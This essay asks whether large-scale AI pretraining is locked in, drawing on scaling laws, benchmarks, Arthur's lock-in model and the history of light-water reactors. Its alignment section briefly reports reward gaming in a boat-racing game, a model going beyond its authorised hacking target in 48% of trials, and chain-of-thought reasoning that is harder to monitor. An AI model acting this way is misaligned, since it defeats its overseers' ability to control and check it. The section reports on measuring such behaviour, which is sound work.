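# Is large-scale pretraining locked in, and would the alternatives be easier to align?

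## Large-scale pretraining, lock-in and what "easier to align" means

Large-scale pretraining is the method behind nearly all the leading AI systems of the mid-2020s, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A developer trains one very large neural network to predict text and other data, then refines it until it works as an assistant, or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. The result is a scaled general model, which is one network pretrained on broad data and refined for many kinds of work.

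The industry has put so much money, equipment and skill into large-scale pretraining that it might struggle to switch even to a better method. Economists call this lock-in, where adopters keep choosing a technology because of its accumulated lead, even when another might have served them better if it had been developed as much. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and oversight is people's ability to inspect, check and correct what the system does. Lock-in would be bad for safety if some neglected design were easier to align, but good for safety if the neglected designs were harder to align.

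### From raw text to a working model

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.51, and a probability of 0.06 gives a loss of 2.81. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Most language models do this with a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its attention layers let each position in a text draw on earlier ones.

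As training runs grow, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call such curves scaling laws, and a common form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. With invented values of 1.7 for the floor, 1.0 for the removable part above it, and 0.05 for α, the loss starts at 2.70. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss drops to 2.59. A hundred times the compute brings it to 2.49, which means that the typical probability of the right token has risen from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 12. The gains are dependable, but halving the removable part would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much.

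Pretraining attracted investment because its results were predictable. As Caputo argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), companies could roughly forecast a model's performance before paying to train it, and the loss tracks practical ability reasonably well. But data have to grow with compute in the right proportion, and text is finite. Caputo cited an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models then used about 15 trillion. He also cited press reports that the big laboratories were disappointed with their latest training runs, and concluded that the "pretraining paradigm" might be ending.

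Later evidence fits only half of that conclusion. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits pretraining together with reinforcement learning and alignment work. So pretraining continued, and developers added another source of progress.

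That source is post-training, which covers everything a developer does to the pretrained network before release. A freshly pretrained network only continues text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the network's answers are scored and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores came mostly from people's ratings at first, but they increasingly come from programs that check the model's solutions to programming tasks or mathematics problems. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use to these automatically checked rewards, though most of models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

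### Five layers of "the paradigm"

People who ask whether the paradigm is locked in can mean at least five different things by it.

| Layer | Dominant choice in 2026 | A departure at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software | Graphics processors and similar chips, with program libraries tuned to them | Chips that imitate the firing of nerve cells |
| Network architecture | The transformer | Hybrids that replace most attention layers |
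| Training objective | Predicting the next token | Predicting an abstract summary of what comes next |
| Recipe | Pretraining on human data, then refinement | Learning by trial and error from the start |
| Preference for one big general model | A single network for all tasks | Small models, or systems of specialised parts |

A developer can change one of these and keep the rest. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards quickly changed the recipe, while the transformer, the chips and the next-token objective stayed the same. *Transformer* describes an older case. Google's DeepMind laboratory built its early reputation on agents that learned by reinforcement, and when OpenAI turned transformers into ChatGPT, DeepMind and its sister group Google Brain rushed to follow. DeepMind gave up its favoured recipe once a rival's worked better, but it kept its neural networks and computers.

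The current challengers are selective in the same way. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to replace next-token prediction with JEPA, a design that predicts compressed representations of data rather than individual words or pixels. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, has founded a company to build systems that learn without any human data. Both men would still train large networks on large computers. The head of Odyssey, a company that builds models of how the physical world behaves, puts such systems at about the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and they will need far more data to repeat the jump to GPT-3. So a developer can abandon next-token prediction and still pursue scale. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the present as a return to the age of research, "just with big computers". OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author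 of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. On this evidence, the hardware looks more entrenched than the architectures and training methods that run on it.

### The bar in late 2026

Anyone who proposes an alternative has to compare it with what scaled general models can already do, and those models are improving quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that AI systems had by then solved every problem in the set at least once and that Epoch AI had declared it saturated. Scores from before June 2026 are for a different version of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and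 removed 7 that month, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems. ProofCouncil, software that organises GPT-6 Astra's work, solved nine for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights), solved none and cost about $2,000.

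Agents are usually measured by their time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to the model's success rate as the human time increases, and finds the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. An eight-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and does not mean that the model works alone for eight hours or could do any eight-hour piece of a professional's job.

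In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. METR's original tasks became too short to give reliable readings above 16 hours, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours is an increase by a factor of roughly 22, which is imprecise because the task sets differ and most of the human times in the newer one are estimates.

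Scaled general models are weaker on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations that its staff could use, and the staff found none of them good enough, although Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, links this weakness to how the models are trained, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work and none met the standard it sets for employees. An alternative to large-scale pretraining that did better on tasks requiring judgment would therefore be worth considering even if it did worse on proofs.

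Comparisons should also account for the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A rival that comes with purpose-built software should be compared with a scaled model that has it too.

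### Goals, readability and control

"Easier to align" runs together three properties that people can measure separately.

Training on a reward can fail to give a system the goals its designers intended. In one early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game received points for hitting targets along the course, and they learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher interviewed by the publication Transformer, thinks that pretraining on human writing reduces this problem, because the network absorbs something close to ordinary human values before any reward applies. If he is right, designs that drop human data give up an advantage. A suitable test is to measure how often a system oversteps its instructions when doing so would help it succeed. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks with a clear boundary.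 GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Readability is a separate matter, because a model can behave well despite bad internals. Transformer describes a study in which researchers trained transformers to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York City, then found a street map inside them full of impossible routes. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from such internal workings. With language models, researchers can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can measure how much the chain of thought leaves out by forbidding written reasoning and seeing how hard a task the model can still do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that the model can still do tasks that take humans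 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

The remaining property is control from outside, meaning how well people or programs can check a system's outputs and how firmly they can limit what it is able to do. Checking a finished program against tests takes little effort, but checking a mathematical argument written in prose takes a lot. Grading First Proof's ten problems took thirty experts two days. People can limit a system by restricting the files, networks and tools it can reach, and by using automatic reviewers to block risky actions.

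OpenAI's figures for two successive models show why a single score for "alignment" would mislead. On its test of safety in computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol caused bad outcomes in 22.0% of cases without an automatic reviewer and 4.3% with one. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 2.4% and 1.8%. The reviewer prevented most of Sol's bad outcomes, while Astra's low rate came mostly from its training. Although Astra's goals improved, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

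### The alignment tax

A safer design usually costs more or can do less, and researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax. Some of it is already visible in products. For example, the safety checks around GPT-6 Astra sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

The scaling law gives a way to express a new kind of model's tax in compute. Suppose that a more readable design leaves the removable part of the loss 5% higher at every scale. With an α of 0.05, the curve is so flat that the developer needs 1.05^20 times the compute to catch up, or about 2.7 times. If the loss is 10% higher, the developer needs about 6.7 times the compute. The tax would shrink with scale for a design with a higher α, but developers would see this in small experiments only if they ran them at several sizes.

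Lock-in makes any such figure harder to interpret. Thousands of engineers have tuned chips, code and training tricks to the transformer. Economists use the term "increasing returns to adoption" for technologies that become more rewarding to choose as more people choose them, and such a technology will look better than newer alternatives for that reason alone. Part of a measured tax may be permanent, and part may come from neglect of the alternatives, which more money and time would remove.

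An alternative that needs less compute could be harder to regulate. Caputo points out that regulators can track large-scale pretraining because it uses scarce chips and a lot of energy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A design that reached the same abilities with far less compute would fall below that threshold, and many more developers could build it.

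Four questions therefore apply to every AI alternative. How does it work? What can it do compared with scaled general models? What does it change for alignment and oversight? What disadvantages would switching to it have, and which of them come from the design itself rather than from past neglect?

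## How technologies get locked in: the light-water reactor

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water rather than heavy water, gas or liquid metal. Some economists argue that light water gained its lead because the US Navy wanted a submarine engine quickly, and that another design might have produced safer or cheaper electricity if it had received the same attention. Reactors are a closer comparison with large-scale pretraining than the typewriter keyboard, the more famous example of lock-in, because reactor designs improve through expensive engineering experience, while a keyboard layout hardly changes.

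### How a small lead becomes permanent

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), presents a simple model of how an early lead can decide which technology dominates a market. According to Arthur's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, and it was not published until 1989.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, in random order, when their old equipment wears out. Each person must immediately choose A or B, knowing what both currently offer, and keeps that technology for good. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns to adoption because engineers learn from experience.

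| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-agent | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds r to its payoff for R-agents and s for S-agents. R-agents initially prefer A because aR is larger than bR, and S-agents initially prefer B because bS is larger than aS.

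An S-agent deserts B once A pays more, which happens when aS + s·nA > bS + s·nB. Rearranging the terms gives

nA − nB > (bS − aS)/s

By the same steps, an R-agent deserts A when

nB − nA > (aR − bR)/r

So people abandon their favourite technology when the other's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their natural preference divided by the gain from each earlier adoption, regardless of the total number of adopters.

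While neither technology has that much of a lead, every R-agent adds one to A's total and every S-agent adds one to B's. A's lead therefore goes up or down by one at each step, as if someone were tossing a fair coin, and mathematicians call such a process a random walk. Once the lead passes either threshold, everyone chooses the leader and the lead can only grow. The thresholds are absorbing barriers, meaning that the walk stops wandering when it reaches one, and sooner or later it will. A's chance of winning is the distance from the starting point to B's barrier, divided by the distance between the two barriers:

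P(A wins) = [(aR − bR)/r] / [(aR − bR)/r + (bS − aS)/s]

A technology is more likely to win if the people who like it are harder to shift, even though they make up only half the market.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates the model with a natural advantage of 2 and a gain of 0.1 per adoption. The first R-agent would get 10 from A and 8 from B, and the first S-agent would get the reverse. The barriers are then at a lead of 2/0.1 = 20 adoptions for either technology. The average number of steps a fair random walk takes to reach a barrier is the product of its starting distances from the two barriers, so the market locks in after about 20 × 20 = 400 adoptions. At that point the leader has about 210 adopters and its rival has 190. The race would look close, at 52.5% to 47.5%, although the outcome is already settled. After another 400 adoptions, all of them for the leader, its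 share would be 76%.

Suppose that A is 60 ahead and a government wants to revive B. An S-agent who chooses A gains 6 from its larger following and loses 2 by giving up B, a net gain of 4, so a subsidy of less than 4 per adopter changes no one's choice. A subsidy between 4 and 8 wins over the S-agents but not the R-agents, so adoption again depends on which type happens to come next, and A stays about 60 ahead. To win over both types, the government has to pay more than 8 per adopter at first, and it can pay less as the lead shrinks. If it pays each adopter just enough to persuade an R-agent, taking A from 60 ahead to 20 behind costs about 324. Putting A 20 behind from a level start would have cost about 21. Arthur therefore advised governments with a clear favourite to support it from the outset, though he warned that they often can't tell which technology deserves the help.

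Lock-in depends on increasing returns. If each adoption made a technology less attractive, as happens with hydroelectric power once the best dam sites are taken, people would turn to its rival, and each technology would settle near half the market. If the gains from experience eventually run out, both technologies may survive.

In Puffert's example neither technology is better overall, because each suits half of the adopters. Arthur's 1989 article added a case in which adopters settle on the technology with the lower total payoff, even though all adopters have the same tastes. Technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B. With 100 adopters, the payoffs from A add up to 1,495, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen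 B.

Arthur concluded that historians shouldn't treat a technology's dominance as proof of its quality. He thought petrol engines had gained their decisive edge over steam in American cars between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers then switched to petrol and increased its lead. A NASA engineer calculated in 1970 that a modern steam engine for cars wouldn't have to weigh more than a conventional one and might use no more fuel. But a calculation is weak evidence about a machine that nobody has mass-produced, and the same problem applies to reactors.

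### A submarine engine on land

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most designs also need a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. It also absorbs some neutrons, so operators have to use enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the most easily split atoms than natural uranium does. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons, so heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium. Gas-graphite reactors use graphite as the moderator and a gas such as carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant.

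Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) traces light water's lead to the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, needed a reactor that was compact and dependable enough for a submarine. He chose light water for the Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, which went to sea under nuclear power in 1955. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in a second submarine, the Seawolf, but the system leaked and the Navy replaced it with a light-water reactor.

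The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the American government was in a hurry to show that it led in peaceful uses of nuclear energy too. In Puffert's summary of Cowan's argument, the political value of a demonstration mattered more than finding the most efficient design. The Navy had already done engineering work on light-water reactors, so the government assigned Rickover's team to build the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. The station opened in 1957 with a reactor that the team had adapted from plans for an aircraft carrier.

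Commercial sales widened light water's lead. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both built reactors for the Navy, offered utilities complete light-water stations at fixed prices and lost money on them. The orders brought construction experience, which made light water the sensible choice for the next customer. France had developed its own gas-graphite reactors but switched to light water at the end of the decade. In terms of Arthur's model, the Navy and the government supplied the early adoptions, and light water's lead had passed the lock-in barrier before its rivals were ready for sale.

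Cowan had some evidence that light water was the poorer design. Engineers credited gas-graphite reactors with wider safety margins, because a large mass of graphite heats up slowly when cooling fails, which gives operators longer to respond. Heavy-water reactors had higher load factors, meaning that their output was closer to what they would have produced by running constantly at full power, partly because operators can refuel them without shutting them down. Cowan also cited cost comparisons that favoured both alternatives.

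But he admitted that nobody can prove light water inferior. A fair comparison would require gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors that had received as much development as light water did, and none exist. The alternatives also have a mixed record. Britain backed gas-cooled graphite reactors for decades, yet Dungeness B, whose construction began in the mid-1960s, supplied no electricity until 1983. Graphite can also burn, as a fire in a military reactor at Windscale showed in 1957.

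Light-water designs still make up more than four in five of the world's power reactors, and the alternatives have survived mostly where governments paid for them. Canada and India rely mainly on heavy-water reactors, and Britain is running the last of its gas-cooled reactors. China has commercially operated a helium-cooled demonstration plant since 2023. In the United States, TerraPower and Kairos Power began construction in 2024 at sites for reactors that use liquid sodium and molten salt, respectively.

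### The case against lock-in

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that such stories mix up three different claims. Path dependence, the broader idea behind lock-in, means that an outcome depends on past events as well as present conditions. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. For example, a factory owner may keep one way of powering the machinery for decades, having considered all the consequences when choosing it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people could have recognised a better, feasible arrangement at the time but failed to adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis regarded only the third degree as a market failure, and they doubted that anyone had found a real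 example.

They used Arthur's own numbers to explain their doubts. If the first adopters can foresee that 100 people will eventually join them, they can see that B will pay better. And if somebody owns B, through a patent for instance, the owner can pay early adopters to choose it. The first would need 6 to make up the difference from A, the second 5.7, and after 20 adoptions later adopters would need no payment. The payments total 63, while moving the whole market of 100 people from A to B is worth 390. An owner who captured only a fifth of that gain would still make a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, therefore describe an inefficient outcome as a profit opportunity for anyone who can organise the move away from it.

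They also questioned how often Arthur's conditions occur. B has to start behind A and improve faster, and they saw little reason to expect rival standards to differ in this way. They added that if early adopters never benefit from later improvements, everyone would rather wait and let others go first. Arthur ruled out waiting by assuming that people's old equipment had worn out. That assumption is reasonable for a factory with a broken machine, but less so for a utility that can postpone a power station or burn coal.

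Liebowitz and Margolis used video recorders as an example of an early lead that did not last. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. VHS cassettes were larger and recorded for longer, which mattered to people who wanted to tape films and football games.

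David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. In his account, QWERTY won because the first touch-typing lessons happened to use it. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because offices had the machines. August Dvorak introduced another layout in the 1930s, but it never replaced QWERTY, although experiments seemed to show that it was much faster. In their best-known challenge to lock-in, *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) traced most of the claims for Dvorak's layout back to his own writings. They found that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised a favourable US Navy study himself. Ergonomic studies that they considered more reliable found an advantage of 2% to 6% at most.

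More recent work also defends the original choice of QWERTY. On the first commercial typewriters, the metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam when a typist used two neighbouring bars in succession. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a count of how often this would happen in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. The count was 146 with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY was therefore a good layout for the typewriters of the 1870s, but this doesn't explain why people kept it after typewriters stopped jamming.

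### The replies

Puffert accepts that switching keyboards now would probably cost more than it gained. But he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which rested on independent schools teaching typing. They suggested that manufacturers could have taught other layouts themselves, but didn't show that any did. Puffert also thinks their argument assumes too much foresight. Nobody choosing a new technology has a table of future payoffs to consult, and if buyers and suppliers all expect A to remain better, none will notice the profit to be made from B.

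Puffert offers British coal wagons as an example of an inefficiency that lasted even though people could see it. The wagons were small and antiquated, and many belonged to collieries. He cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulations required them either to carry the old wagons or to compensate the owners. The wagons lasted until the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War. Liebowitz and Margolis had relied on an earlier study by Van Vleck that found the small wagons efficient. Puffert explains that Van Vleck's lower estimate of the savings came largely from assuming that ownership and regulation would stay the same.

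David (1999) argued in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* that the critics had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He said that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win when returns are increasing, so anyone who believes that it did win should provide evidence. He also thought it circular to infer that nothing is wrong because no firm has stepped in to fix it. Switching may not be profitable for one firm, given what everyone else has chosen, even if it would be profitable for everyone to switch together. He is right about the circularity, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't show that any particular technology is inferior. David called light water a suboptimal technology without setting out the evidence.

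Liebowitz and Margolis's objections are weaker for reactors than for video recorders. Nobody in the 1950s knew what mature versions of the competing designs would cost, so foresight could not have helped much. If light water was a mistake, it looks like second-degree path dependence, unless the government could have afforded to try more designs before settling on one. Cowan explored that possibility in a 1991 model in which each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits. Private buyers may stop experimenting too soon because later buyers receive much of the benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that a planner could in principle avoid the resulting error.

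Ownership didn't help the rivals either. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised their early customers, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect owners to do, but they subsidised the design they already knew how to build. An owner will subsidise even an inferior technology if the owner of the better one has less money or less confidence in it. Liebowitz and Margolis also limited their optimism to private markets, but the decisive early customers for reactors were a navy and a government.

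### Telling lock-in from quality

A technology may dominate because it is locked in, because it is better, or both. We can't tell which from its market share, but the explanations lead to different predictions about other situations.

| Evidence to look for | If the leader is locked in | If the leader is simply better |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons for the early choice | They had little to do with the technology's later use | The technology already did the later job best |
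| Separate markets with different histories | They often settle on different technologies | They converge on one |
| A large, temporary push for a rival | The rival keeps its gains when the push ends | People go back to the leader |
| Users who could switch alone and keep the benefit | They switch while others stay | They stay with the leader |
| Rivals with equal development | At least one matches or beats the leader | The leader stays ahead |

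The Navy chose light water because it wanted a compact engine, and it had no need for cheap electricity, which suggests lock-in. David considered this kind of evidence essential to a case for path dependence, which he thought must show that several stable paths were open and that whoever chose between them gave little weight to the consequences that later mattered. Such evidence establishes only that history mattered, since the Navy could have picked the best civilian design by luck.

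Comparing countries is less conclusive. Canada stayed with heavy water, as the lock-in explanation would predict. France and later Britain bought light-water reactors after long experience with gas and graphite, perhaps because light water was better and perhaps because they wanted to benefit from American firms' experience. The comparison works well only if the countries don't learn from one another. The evidence on video recorders is easier to interpret, because Liebowitz and Margolis found that consumers overwhelmingly preferred VHS wherever they had a choice, even though Betamax had started first.

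Temporary support for a trailing technology tests its potential only if the support is large enough. In the worked example, a subsidy of 3 would fail at a lead of 60 even if B could become the better technology. A small programme that achieves nothing is therefore weak evidence that the leader deserves its position.

Liebowitz and Margolis suggested looking at large users, arguing that firms with many typists would have switched to Dvorak's layout if it offered significant advantages. This test is fair for keyboards, because a firm can retrain its own staff and keep the benefit, but poor for reactors, because the utility that orders the first plant of a new type pays for lessons that later customers get more cheaply. An AI developer is in between, since it can keep a better training method secret for a time but has already invested heavily in the existing one.

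Developing the rival designs equally would be the most direct test, but it is usually the most expensive. Researchers can instead plot each design's cost or reliability against engineers' experience with it, and compare the designs at the same level of experience. They also need to compare how fast the designs are improving. In Arthur's example of a bad choice, B is worse than A at equal experience until the thirtieth adoption and better from then on, so a comparison after ten adoptions of each would have wrongly favored A.

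## The money, chips, software and researchers behind scaled models

Light-water reactors improved as engineers built more of them, and scaled general models may be gaining in a similar way. Capital, chips, software, researchers' skills and results that investors can predict could give these models increasing returns to adoption. But an advantage locks the industry in only if rival designs can't share it. For instance, a data centre that can train any neural network makes large networks cheaper without favouring the transformer.

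### Capital

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are paying for much of the equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much they tell investors they will spend on buildings and machinery.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
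| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. In the third quarter, for example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending.

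The companies have also committed to spending in later years. Google told investors in October that it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its planned spending for 2026.

The equipment a company already owns can affect its next decision, even though the money it spent on that equipment shouldn't. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts six years (the life Google generally assumes for its servers) and needs $2,000 a year of electricity and upkeep. A buyer with no chips would prefer a rival chip that did the same work for less than $7,000 a year, including the purchase price. A company that already owns the first chip and can't resell it will replace it early only if the rival's total cost is below $2,000 a year.

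An alternative that runs on existing chips doesn't face this hurdle. Growing investment also makes the hurdle less important for alternatives that need new chips. The four companies invested $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of everything they have ever invested, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. At that rate, they have yet to buy most of the equipment they will own in three years. Google's commitments limit its freedom only to the extent that they tie it to particular chips.

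The spending has cut the companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. The companies now need scaled models to earn revenue soon, which makes it harder to wait ten years for another design to mature. But a shortage of cash would make a cheaper method more attractive.

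### Chips and the hardware lottery

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that research ideas often succeed because they fit the chips and software of the day, whatever their other merits. She called this the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks, which failed for decades before they succeeded. By the end of the 1980s researchers knew how to train networks with several layers, but they lacked suitable machines. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a large table of weights, which takes thousands of independent multiplications. An ordinary processor does only a few of these at a time, while a graphics processor (GPU), originally designed for video games, does thousands at once.

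Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind point out on the blog Computer Architecture Today that in 2012 Google's DistBelief ran on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while the image-recognition network AlexNet needed two GPUs. They worry that GPUs now hold back other ideas, as ordinary processors once held back neural networks. Researchers express their ideas as matrix multiplications because the chips do those well, and manufacturers then make the chips even better at them. Unusual chips also have trouble attracting users without software, and developers have little reason to write that software until the chips have users.

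The fast feedforward network is one idea that suits GPUs badly. It replaces a large multiplication with a series of branching decisions, so each input passes through only a small part of the layer. Ten yes-or-no decisions are enough to choose among 1,024 branches. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but GPUs work best when they do the same arithmetic for every input.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing argument. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's view, which he calls the "bitter lesson", is that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. If he is right, matrix multiplication became dominant on its merits, and concentrating on one kind of chip speeds up progress for everyone. Unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks for decades, but we can't infer from that which good idea, if any, today's hardware is delaying.

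Some companies have tried to specialise much further. Etched was founded in 2021 to build chips for particular AI models, and in 2024 it announced one that would run only transformers. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company has since switched to chips that support a variety of architectures. Etched already had $1 billion in signed sales contracts by June 2026, according to *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (Stanciuc, 2026).

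Taalas instead builds the weights of a single model into the chip. An ordinary AI chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, which a hardwired chip avoids. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the first Taalas chip runs at 16,960 tokens a second, about 48 times the speed of Nvidia's GPUs. That chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas.

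Changing more than a small add-on to a hardwired model requires a new chip, so the owner is committed to one model for the life of a chip. The manufacturer can switch models quickly, because making a new chip takes about two months, according to 华尔街见闻's *失业小哥7000行代码，复刻了AMD重金收购的AI芯片！* (2026). Hardwiring also makes oversight harder, because if someone discovers a dangerous flaw in the model, its developer can't retrain it on the chips that customers already have.

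Extropic's experience is better evidence of lock-in, because it shows that even a manufacturer of unconventional hardware found it worthwhile to adapt to the dominant design. The company makes chips that compute with random fluctuations, and it expects them to lead eventually to new kinds of model. Yet in September 2026 it released a family of models that resemble transformers. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) attributes this choice to the enormous demand for running transformers. The company also proposes pairing its chips with the GPUs that data centres already own.

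### Software

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well AI software moves from one kind of chip to another. They tested PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three libraries of ready-made functions for building neural networks, on an Nvidia GPU and on a TPU, Google's own AI chip. For each library, they ran the library's own tests on about 65 functions, made up of the 20 most heavily used and a random sample of the rest.

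| Library | Functions that failed on the GPU | Functions that failed on the TPU | Functions that ran slower on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Of the PyTorch functions, 17% failed completely on the TPU and 27% failed in part, passing some tests but not others. Of those that worked on both chips, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. In the worst case, a sorting function took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, about 6,000 times as long.

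These results probably overstate how much a real training run would slow down if moved to another chip. The tests were short, so fixed delays, such as sending data to the chip, could take much longer than the calculation itself. A convolution, one of the heavier operations in image recognition, took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, a much smaller slowdown. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that long training runs may behave differently.

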